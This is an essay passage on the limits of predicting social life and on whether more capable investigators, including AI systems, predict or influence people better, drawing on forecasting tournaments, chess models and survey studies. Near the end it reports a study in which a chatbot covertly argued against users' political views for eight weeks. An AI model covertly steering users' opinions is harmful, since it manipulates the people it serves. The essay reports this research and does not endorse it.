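An engineer can predict traffic by assuming only that drivers take the quickest route, though she would get it wrong if she ignored their choices. Her prediction doesn't depend on how her intelligence compares with theirs. People are harder to predict when they find an option that the planner left out. In 1989 Mexico City banned most cars from its roads on one weekday each, according to the last digit of the number plate. Some households bought a second car with a different digit. The economist Lucas Davis later found no sign of cleaner air, and evidence that the number of cars had grown.

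Averages can also be predictable without a model of anyone's mind, but a small correlation between people's choices is enough to spoil this. Suppose that each of N people buys a product with probability p. If r is the correlation between any two people's choices, the share who buy has a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p)(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r)].

With a million people, p at one half and no correlation, the standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, so a forecaster who knows p will almost always be right to within 0.2 points. If the correlation is only 0.01, the standard deviation is 5 points, a hundred times as much, and adding another million people makes almost no difference. The formula does not include people's intelligence, and correlated behavior does not require strategy, since even sheep can stampede. People may buy the same thing because each has guessed what the others will do, or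 because they all saw the same advertisement.

When the parts of a system have few options and respond to little, like drivers on a single road, an investigator can usually ignore their intelligence. Intelligence matters more when each person's best choice depends on what others expect, and most when people can invent something new. The parity claim may be right about such systems. Many of them are in the bottom right of the table, though bubbles and recessions also involve feedback and missing data, which would make them hard to understand even if their parts were much simpler.

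### When the whole knows more than its parts

So far we have compared the investigator with a single component. But a system may be able to do things that none of its components can, and then the relevant comparison may be with the whole system.

Hayek gave the best-known argument of this sort in 1945, in "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He pointed out that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places. One person knows of a ship that is about to sail half empty, and another knows which flats will soon be vacant. Nobody could collect all this knowledge, partly because it changes before anyone could write it down, but prices let people use it anyway. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers all over the world, hardly any of whom need to know why, then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn.

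Hayek's argument against central planning also applies to anyone who wants to predict an economy in detail. She would need the knowledge that prices draw on, and no one person she could interview or imitate has all of it. A cleverer investigator would have the same problem. The argument doesn't require traders to be particularly intelligent, and Gode and Sunder's random programs fit it rather well. Trading among the programs achieved nearly all the possible gains, although no single program knew all the values and costs.

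Saying that the market is more intelligent than the people in it is a further step, because only an agent has an intellectual level and it is unclear when a group is an agent. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of people and AI, discussed this problem with Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system is an agent if describing it in terms of what it wants and believes is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a description of the cat's muscles and nerves would fill many books and be less useful. By this test, a company that predictably raises its prices when a rival closes is an agent, and so are its managers.

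Kulveit thinks that we lack a good formal theory of agents composed of other agents. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies or two people, but not the relation between a company and its staff. Social choice theory studies how groups combine their members' preferences, but the result is typically something like a contract or a decision rather than another agent. It also has no simple way to express that a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit's hardest example is a cult whose members have come to want whatever the cult wants. Comparing their goals with the cult's would reveal no conflict, yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency. Kulveit considers the relation between a market and its traders the best existing model, because each influences the other.

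A reader of one of Kulveit's essays proposed a simple model of when a group has a purpose of its own. In this model, a decision counts as intentional if it would be the single best choice under some combination of beliefs and goals. The same test works for one agent or for several taken together, so individuals and groups can be compared on a common scale.

In matching pennies, both players can act intentionally even though the pair has no purpose of its own. Suppose that both players toss their coins. One of them may believe that her opponent foresees any definite choice she makes but can't foresee a toss. She would then expect to lose every time if she chose heads or tails, and to win half the time if she tossed, so tossing is her single best choice. The other player can reason in the same way, so both decisions are intentional. Together, the two tosses produce each of the four possible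 results a quarter of the time. Whatever values a goal assigns to those results, tossing yields their average, which can't be higher than the highest of them. No goal would make tossing the pair's single best choice, so the pair fails the test for having a purpose. If both players show heads instead, the pair passes the test, since its goal could have been two heads.

The example also shows that the test is weak. An observer can choose the goal after seeing the result, so almost any definite result passes. Two strangers who happen to arrive at a bus stop together would count as a pair that wanted to meet. The reader who proposed the model called it extremely simplistic and thought that a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. Kulveit's own test avoids this problem by requiring the goal to provide a short and useful description, but it sets no threshold for either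 quality.

Without a better theory, claims about the intelligence of societies are hard to assess. *The other superintelligence*, an essay by a scientist, argues that human groups are literally superintelligent, because countries form goals and act on them, no citizen knows all the details, and groups have more of every important ability than individuals do. If this is right, premise 3 is wrong, because a sociologist studying her country is studying something more capable than she is. Even an investigator cleverer than any citizen might be less capable than the country.

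However, groups do worse than individuals at some things. Suppose that three voters rank options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A society can therefore build satellites that no citizen could build alone and still be worse than most citizens at ranking options consistently. Investigators also work in groups, like the 6,500 people who attended the conference to study the Earth together.

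The outcome of a more capable agent's actions can also be easier to predict than the outcome of an equal's. Someone who has just learnt chess can't predict which moves a grandmaster will make against her, because she would have to play as well as a grandmaster to find them, but she can be very confident that she will lose. Similarly, if a company is better at making money than any of its managers, an outsider may find it easy to predict that it will leave an unprofitable market, but very hard to predict how. The outsider can make such predictions only if she knows what the company is trying to achieve, and three managers with different rankings may not have agreed on that.

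## How much of social life can be predicted by any method

If an outsider wrongly predicts that a company will close one of its offices, there are three possible reasons. The managers may have decided by tossing a coin. They may have relied on a report that she never saw. Or she may have had all the information she needed and reasoned badly. A more capable investigator with the same information would have done better only in the last case. Usually nobody can tell which reason explains a single mistake, but researchers can estimate roughly how much each contributes over many predictions.

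### Three sources of error

Let Y be the outcome and p the prediction. Let d be the average outcome among people who look the same in the data, and a the average outcome among people who are alike in everything that anyone could have found out in time. Then, averaging over many people,

mean (Y − p)² = mean (Y − a)² + mean (a − d)² + mean (d − p)².

The first term on the right is error due to chance, the second is due to information missing from the data, and the third is due to the model. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) combines the first two terms as irreducible error, which no method can remove without more information, and calls the third learning error.

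Suppose half the pupils in a school have a private tutor. Pupils with a tutor have a 90 per cent chance of passing an exam, and the others have a 50 per cent chance. The data don't show who has a tutor, so all the pupils look the same, and a faulty model gives each of them a 60 per cent chance when the true average is 70. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean squared error is 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.17 of this, the missing information for 0.04 and the faulty model for 0.01. A more capable investigator with the same data could remove only the 0.01 that comes from the model.

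Researchers often report R², which compares a method's squared error with the error from always predicting the average. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that does no better than the average scores 0. In this example, always predicting the average of 70 per cent gives an error of 0.21, so an investigator who knew about the tutors and made no mistakes would still have an R² of only 0.19. An investigator can therefore get a low score despite completely understanding how tutors affect pupils' chances.

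### The same families defeat every team

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. They were given six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

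The best of the 160 teams achieved an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They also tended to predict the same families badly, especially those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

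Social scientists had published more than 750 articles based on this survey, so Salganik and colleagues asked how researchers could understand these lives and still predict them so badly. Perhaps the understanding is poor, perhaps prediction is a bad test of it, or perhaps the understanding is correct but doesn't yet include a theory of why lives are hard to predict.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. Many of these families had a child whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school and usually worked upstairs where his parents could see him. In the term covered by the survey, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but his was 1.75. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps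 because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when her mother could not be relied on. Another girl had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but they fought and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

The surveys missed information in these cases for three different reasons. Charles moved to the basement after the last survey used for prediction, nobody asked about Lola's neighbour, and the question about mothers was too coarse. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for most children. Hindsight may also have influenced their explanations, although the main interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades. Some children who play games in basements presumably get good grades, and the interviews can't show how many.

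The model's share of the error, the learning error, may have been large too, even though so many teams did equally badly. If every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, so hardly any two families would be alike. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate and pairwise effects, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from about 2,000 families. Adding more families would reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could make learning harder.

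An investigator who already knew a lot about how lives turn out could work with data on fewer families, because she would know which of the 500,500 numbers to ignore. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone has such knowledge. So the teams may have scored similarly partly because they all lacked it, and a more capable investigator might not.

The six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (0.62), the household's income (0.53) and whether the child's carer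 was married to the other biological parent (0.63).

Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a regression that used only the most informative variable. The median improvement in R² was 0.01. The improvement for height was 0.29, but only because the simple regression used just the child's sex. Adding the child's height at age nine to that regression made it match the complex model. These results come from half of the families. They also come from standard methods, and newer ones might do better.

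Cantrell and colleagues found that adults were easier to predict than teenagers. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. The parity claim suggests the reverse, since adults are the researchers' equals and fifteen-year-olds may not quite be. The difference may be due to adults' lives being more settled, though the study doesn't rule out other explanations.

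### Running the same market eight times

The role of chance in a child's life is hard to measure because each child grows up only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running the same market several times. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned these visitors to eight separate "worlds", and every song started with no downloads in each world.

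A song's share of the downloads varied more between the worlds than between groups of people who had chosen independently. When visitors could see the download counts, the popular songs were also more popular and the unpopular ones less popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

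A simple model shows how this can happen even if an investigator knows everything about the songs. Suppose that two equally good songs start with one download each, and that each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Before the market opens, no amount of analysis can improve on a prediction of 50 per cent, which gives an R² of zero. But if 70 of the first 100 visitors pick the first song, its final share will probably be close to 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

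Salganik, Dodds and Watts concluded that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This is slightly too strong, because the worlds had different visitors, who arrived in different orders, and someone who knew every visitor's tastes and arrival time might have predicted the hits. But she could not have learnt those things from the songs or from the tastes of teenagers in general, and record companies don't know them either.

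*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which the researchers changed the download counts to reverse the songs' apparent popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so, though the very best songs recovered in the end. The researchers could therefore influence which songs succeeded without being able to predict how an undisturbed market would turn out.

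In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times Twitter users would retweet a post, using only what was known before it appeared. Their data covered 852 million posts with links from February 2015. Predictions based on a post's content had an R² below 0.05. The best model reached 0.42 for all the posts and 0.48 for those with the fullest data. A single variable, the average number of retweets the user's earlier posts had received, predicted almost as well as all the variables combined.

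To find out whether better data would help, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading like an infection through a network of seven million users. A predictor that knew exactly who had started each post and how infectious it was achieved an R² of about 0.93 when all posts were equally infectious, but only 0.60 when infectiousness typically varied by 15 per cent from post to post. R² was also sensitive to errors in the predictor's estimate of infectiousness. In one case, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

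Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limit is probably not far above the 0.48 they had achieved. This conclusion depends on how well the simulation represents real users. In the simulation, each user passes on a post by chance, whereas a real user may do so because it mentions her home town. An investigator who knew such things about millions of users could attribute less of their behavior to chance, but would need far more data than Martin and colleagues had.

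### Experts against straight lines

Forecasts about a whole country should be easier than forecasts about one family or one post, because many individual quirks cancel out. In 2020 the psychologist Igor Grossmann founded a group to test how well social scientists make such forecasts. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports that 86 teams received data on past trends and made 359 forecasts of how measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias would change each month over a year.

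On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than those from simple statistical methods, such as predicting the past average, repeating the latest value or extending a straight line. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data.

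The experts may have been unable to do much better, either because a measure hardly changed from month to month or because it jumped for reasons nobody foresaw. The tournament took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so both may have happened. But some of the error was avoidable, because teams with the same past data did better or worse depending on how they used it. A more capable investigator could at least have avoided the methods that did worse than a straight line.

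### Four million people or one question

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling any outcome unpredictable on the basis of such results. Error is irreducible only given particular information, and nobody can know what researchers will be able to measure in future. They also point out that the role of chance depends on the question. For example, it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. They are right that a failed prediction can't prove an outcome to be random. But this also means that no number of failures could show that better data won't help, so researchers need some other way to estimate the limit to prediction.

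*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on government registers covering about four million people, with details of their work, income, homes and relatives, in most cases going back to the mid-1990s. Other models used a survey whose training data included known outcomes for only 987 people.

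Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions. It is high only if a model identifies most of the people who had a child and wrongly picks few who did not. The best register model scored 0.59. It identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but only 55 per cent of those it picked had one. The best survey model scored 0.76. It identified 66 per cent of the people who had a child, and 91 per cent of those it picked had one. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made a high score easier, but the survey model still scored 0.63 after an adjustment for this. When Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model made larger errors. It had about 4,000 times as many people to learn from, but this did not make up for the information missing from the registers.

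Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A regression on this answer alone scored 0.64, better than most of the survey entries. Without the answer, the best model did much worse. People can tell an investigator what they plan to do, although the ability to plan is also one reason to think they are harder to predict than comets. Their answers help only if they tell the truth and then keep to the plan, which Scriven's contrapredictive agent would not do.

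More data of the same kind brought little improvement. The register model improved hardly at all after its first 100,000 people, and the survey model improved little after about 1,000. Combining the best models did not help either, and the top five register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model did help, because the two sources contained different information. The survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

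More advanced methods did no better. Two register teams used the order of events in people's lives. One adapted life2vec, which treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The other trained a language model on written versions of the records. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning method, which combined many simple decision trees. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted a larger language model to survey data, so that its predictions can also draw on the other text it was trained on. This could supply some of the outside knowledge that Lundberg and colleagues thought was missing, but the Dutch result gives no reason to expect a large gain.

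To estimate the limit set by chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known. Everyone acted on their intentions, but chance affected how soon they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. Even the lower figures are well above the teams' scores.

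The real limit could be lower, because the simulated people never changed their minds, lost a partner or put off trying. It could also be higher, because better medical tests might predict some of what the simulation treated as chance. Part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 may be due to illnesses that neither source recorded, or to couples who separated in 2022, so the gap does not measure how much a cleverer analyst could gain.

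In both the American and the Dutch competitions, complex models did little better than a simple model with a well-chosen variable, which suggests that greater modelling power would not have helped much with those data. But all the teams were human, and so were the people who chose what to record. Survey designers asked about what they thought mattered, and officials kept the records they needed to run the country. A more capable investigator might have asked for something else, and a single answer can improve predictions a great deal, as the answer to the question about having children did. She might have thought to ask about Lola's neighbour, but nothing she could have asked Charles when he was nine would have revealed where he would do his schoolwork in one particular term six years later.

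## Whether more capable investigators do better

The investigator who might have thought to ask about Lola's neighbour was imaginary, but real investigators also differ in capability. Some people reason better than others, some groups organise themselves so that they do better than their members would alone, and some machines outperform everyone at particular tasks. Only the machines could be at a higher intellectual level than the people they study, so they most directly test step (5), that a more capable investigator would be better placed. Studies of people and groups show how much investigators can improve while remaining at the same level as their subjects.

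### Abler people and organised groups

The Good Judgment Project, which found the superforecasters, was one of six teams in a forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the teams gave probabilities for hundreds of political events, months to a year ahead. The project's leaders, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers, combined them, and focused especially on the most accurate 2 per cent.

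According to figures that AI Impacts quotes, the project beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. It also beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts by 25 or 30 per cent, even though the analysts had classified information. The project's forecasters made up for having less information by making better use of what they had.

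Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, credit four things for more accurate forecasts: training people to avoid common biases, rewarding careful reasoning in teams and markets, putting the best forecasters together, and improving the formulas that combine forecasts. A simple average can be too cautious. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, have entirely separate evidence, and each arrive at 70 per cent. Each one's evidence gives odds of 7 to 3, so the combined evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. Forecasters' evidence usually overlaps, so a good formula moves the average only part of the way towards 84 per cent.

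*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had just been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average in later years. Some of their sustained accuracy may be due to the elite teams they joined, since even teams of ordinary forecasters beat the combined crowd by about 10 per cent.

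These gains are for forecasts of events within about a year. In an earlier study of 284 experts, Tetlock found that they could beat chance most easily one year ahead and did about as well as random guessing three to five years ahead. The tournament's questions were too short-range to show whether superforecasters can beat chance that far ahead.

Markets also combine what many people know. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts for 16 American elections, made the day before the vote, with prices on the betting site Polymarket. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101 (lower is better). Good Judgment sells these forecasts. Alaska was still undecided when it published the figures, but the superforecasters would have led either way. Much of their lead came from Iowa, where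 they gave the winner a 52 per cent chance and the market gave him 43. A different result in that close race would have removed most or all of the lead.

Superforecasters are presumably about as capable as the people whose decisions they predict. Their success therefore counts against a strong version of premise 2, that an investigator cannot adequately model an agent as capable as itself, at least if giving good probabilities counts as adequate.

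### Playing well and predicting players

It is hard to say how much more capable a machine is than a voter, but chess ratings measure how well people and machines play. Under the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above her opponent should score about 76 per cent of the game points. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human. If greater ability were enough to predict less able agents, these programs should be very good at predicting people's moves.

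*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) tested how well two of the strongest chess programs, Stockfish and Leela, predict human moves. Neither predicted more than about 46 per cent of players' moves at any level. The paper also introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on games between people of roughly the same rating, from 1100 to 1900. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46 per cent to over 52 per cent, and across these ratings every version of Maia predicted moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela.

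Strong chess programs usually choose a move by searching through what could happen after it. Adding search to Maia made it worse at predicting people's moves. To see why, suppose that 30 per cent of players at some level find the best move in a position, while 50 per cent make the same tempting mistake. A program that always names the best move will predict 30 per cent of these players' moves correctly, and a model that has learnt the mistake from past games will predict 50 per cent, though it may play much worse.

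A model of stronger players also predicted moves less accurately than a model of players at the same level as those being predicted. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learnt from, and the lowest accuracy, 46 per cent, came from using the 1900 version to predict players rated 1100. This fits the view that being similar to the agents it studies helps an investigator more than being more capable than them.

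Later models cover more of what players do. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine networks with a single one and tests whether its predictions change sensibly from one level to the next. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which also predicts how long people think and when they resign. Both improved on the first Maia's accuracy by only a few percentage points. No model given only the position and the ratings could come close to 100 per cent, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

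Outplaying people and modelling them are therefore different abilities. The chess results don't show that a stronger player must be bad at prediction, because nobody designed Stockfish to predict people. A grandmaster who coaches children may know which mistakes they will make, but she learnt this by watching children play, and another equally strong grandmaster may not know.

### Predicting people in the laboratory

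Psychologists have usually built a separate model for each kind of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to model many kinds at once in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected over 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, described them in ordinary language, and trained an existing language model further on these descriptions to produce a model called Centaur.

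Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training the language model Llama on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the rest. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what a person actually chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), compared with about 57 per cent (e^−0.56) for the specialised models. Llama reached about 56 per cent without the extra training.

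Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from those in its training data. It did better than Llama on a task that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, on a task with three options instead of two, and on logic problems, a subject absent from its training data. In another test, using simple economic games, it correctly predicted 64 per cent of people's choices but only 35 per cent of those made by an artificial agent with matched statistics. Human participants had also predicted people better than the artificial agent, so Centaur's skill, like theirs, seems to be specific to people.

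Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relied on clues in the answers. On the four tasks where it had done best, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it beat those models even when it was given only the previous choices and no description of the task. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can often predict the next one without information about the task. Centaur did better with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

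Other critics accept the predictions but deny that they amount to understanding. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that two systems can produce the same choices by different processes. Both objections concern explanation, so a bank that wants to know which customers will repay a loan can ignore them. They matter more when circumstances change. If a model has learnt only which choices tend to follow which others, there is no particular reason to expect its predictions to be right in situations unlike those in its training data.

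### Predicting what an experiment will find

A person's next choice in a familiar task is easier to predict than how people will respond to something new. *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 answered as a representative sample of Americans would, and the predicted effects came from comparing its answers under different conditions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 could not simply have been repeating results it had read.

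Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still be the wrong size, as they would if every prediction were twice the true effect. Early models also struggled when the effect of one factor depended on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 per cent of the interactions, such as a message that persuades young people but annoys older ones.

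GPT-4 is now several generations old. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested much newer models on the plans that economists register before they run a study. The models could not search the web, and the results had appeared only after the models' training data ended. Vivalt also excluded studies with earlier public results and asked the models to report any result they remembered. Effects were in standard deviations of the outcome, so a tutoring scheme that raised marks by 2, where marks have a standard deviation of 10, would have an effect of 0.2. These were the mean squared errors on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026:

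| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47 per cent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Part of the remaining error came from the experiments, which measure effects imprecisely because they have a limited number of participants. Where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the error was 0.0145, 62 per cent below the figure for predicting no effect. The models' ranges were also a good guide to their accuracy, since they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

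This is some of the best evidence for step (5), because the models answered the same questions and the weakest made the largest errors. But the newer models differed little from one another, and chance could explain some of those differences. The baselines were simple rules rather than expert economists, and a few unusual papers accounted for much of the error.

Other studies from late 2026 are more cautious. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that in three foreign-policy experiments, simulated participants moved in the same direction as real ones, but sometimes by the wrong amount. They recommend using simulations to choose which experiments are worth running. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) warns that a model can imitate what people do without predicting how they will respond to an intervention. It adds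 that small models, with about a billion parameters, match much of the accuracy of far larger ones after training on the same experiments. In familiar kinds of study, records of past participants therefore seem to matter more than the investigator's general ability.

### Simulating a particular person

Most of these predictions concern averages. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate individuals by giving a language model a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) reports that the simulations reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

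The comparison with a retest is needed because people don't always answer the same way twice. If someone repeats 80 per cent of her answers on the retest, a simulation that matches 68 per cent of her first answers scores 85 per cent. Simulations given only facts such as age, sex and political leaning scored about 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points. Some of that gain may have come from people giving away their answers in the interview. For example, a woman who spends ten minutes praising her church reveals a good deal about how she will answer questions on religion.

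These scores look much better than those in the Fragile Families Challenge, but Park's simulations predicted what people would say about themselves within weeks, whereas the Challenge teams had to predict what would happen to a child six years later. A simulation of Charles might have described his opinions of school perfectly without any information about the basement.

### Machines against the best human forecasters

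Researchers testing whether machines predict events better than people do must keep the machines from learning the answers in advance. In one method, called backtesting, they ask a model about past events and try to hide anything written since. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that the forecasting site Metaculus distrusts such results because later information often leaks through. Metaculus instead runs tournaments about events that haven't happened yet.

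In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on 99 questions, without showing the AI systems the professionals' forecasts. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether a company would file to sell shares by a certain date. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities each team gave the actual outcome. The AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25.

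*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the next round, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individuals were still human, though in the spring nine of the ten professionals had beaten every machine. Adding more machines didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12, because the many weak ones made the combined forecast worse than the few good ones would have made alone.

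The comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. Superforecasters had still been ahead in October 2025. The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had estimated how they would have done since.

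Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison mostly worked alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that some systems may just copy prices from betting markets. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores for 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, and found that none reliably beat the market prices. A system that copies those prices benefits from thousands of people's research, so its accuracy may reflect the traders' ability rather than its own.

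These results put the best machines about level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. That is less than their other abilities might suggest. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that such models now solve important open problems in mathematics. Unlike a mathematician, who has everything she needs in the statement of the problem, a forecaster needs facts that may not exist yet. The best people may therefore already be near the limit for short-range questions, as Heninger and Johnson would expect, or the machines may not have passed them yet. The rise from −20 to −1.25 took about a year, and a single result since then is too little to show a ceiling.

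Most of these questions also ask only what will happen. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if one party won an election. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Conditional forecasts aren't enough for choosing a policy either, because a bad economy might cause both the election result and the crash.

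Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using a computer strategy game about building civilisations to check causal forecasts, because nobody can rerun an election to check one. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, though the game is much simpler than the real world.

### Changing people's minds

Someone who cannot predict a system may still be able to influence it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. More capable investigators therefore seem to do better if understanding is judged by the ability to intervene with known effect.

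How much an AI changes people's opinions depends heavily on how it tries to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

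Persuading people may not require a good model of them. In earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, which they can do without any information about the person. Tailoring the message to the person made little difference.

These experiments also don't show that anyone can steer a society. If 5 per cent of voters have a conversation that moves each of them by 21 points, average opinion moves by about one point, provided nobody else reacts. But the other party can use the same machine, newspapers can report what is going on, and the voters will talk to friends who heard the opposite. In Granovetter's crowd, persuading one person to wait a little longer could prevent a riot of 100 people or make no difference, depending on which person it was. An experiment that compares separate individuals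 measures the effect on each of them, but not what happens between them afterwards.

### Passing the understanding back

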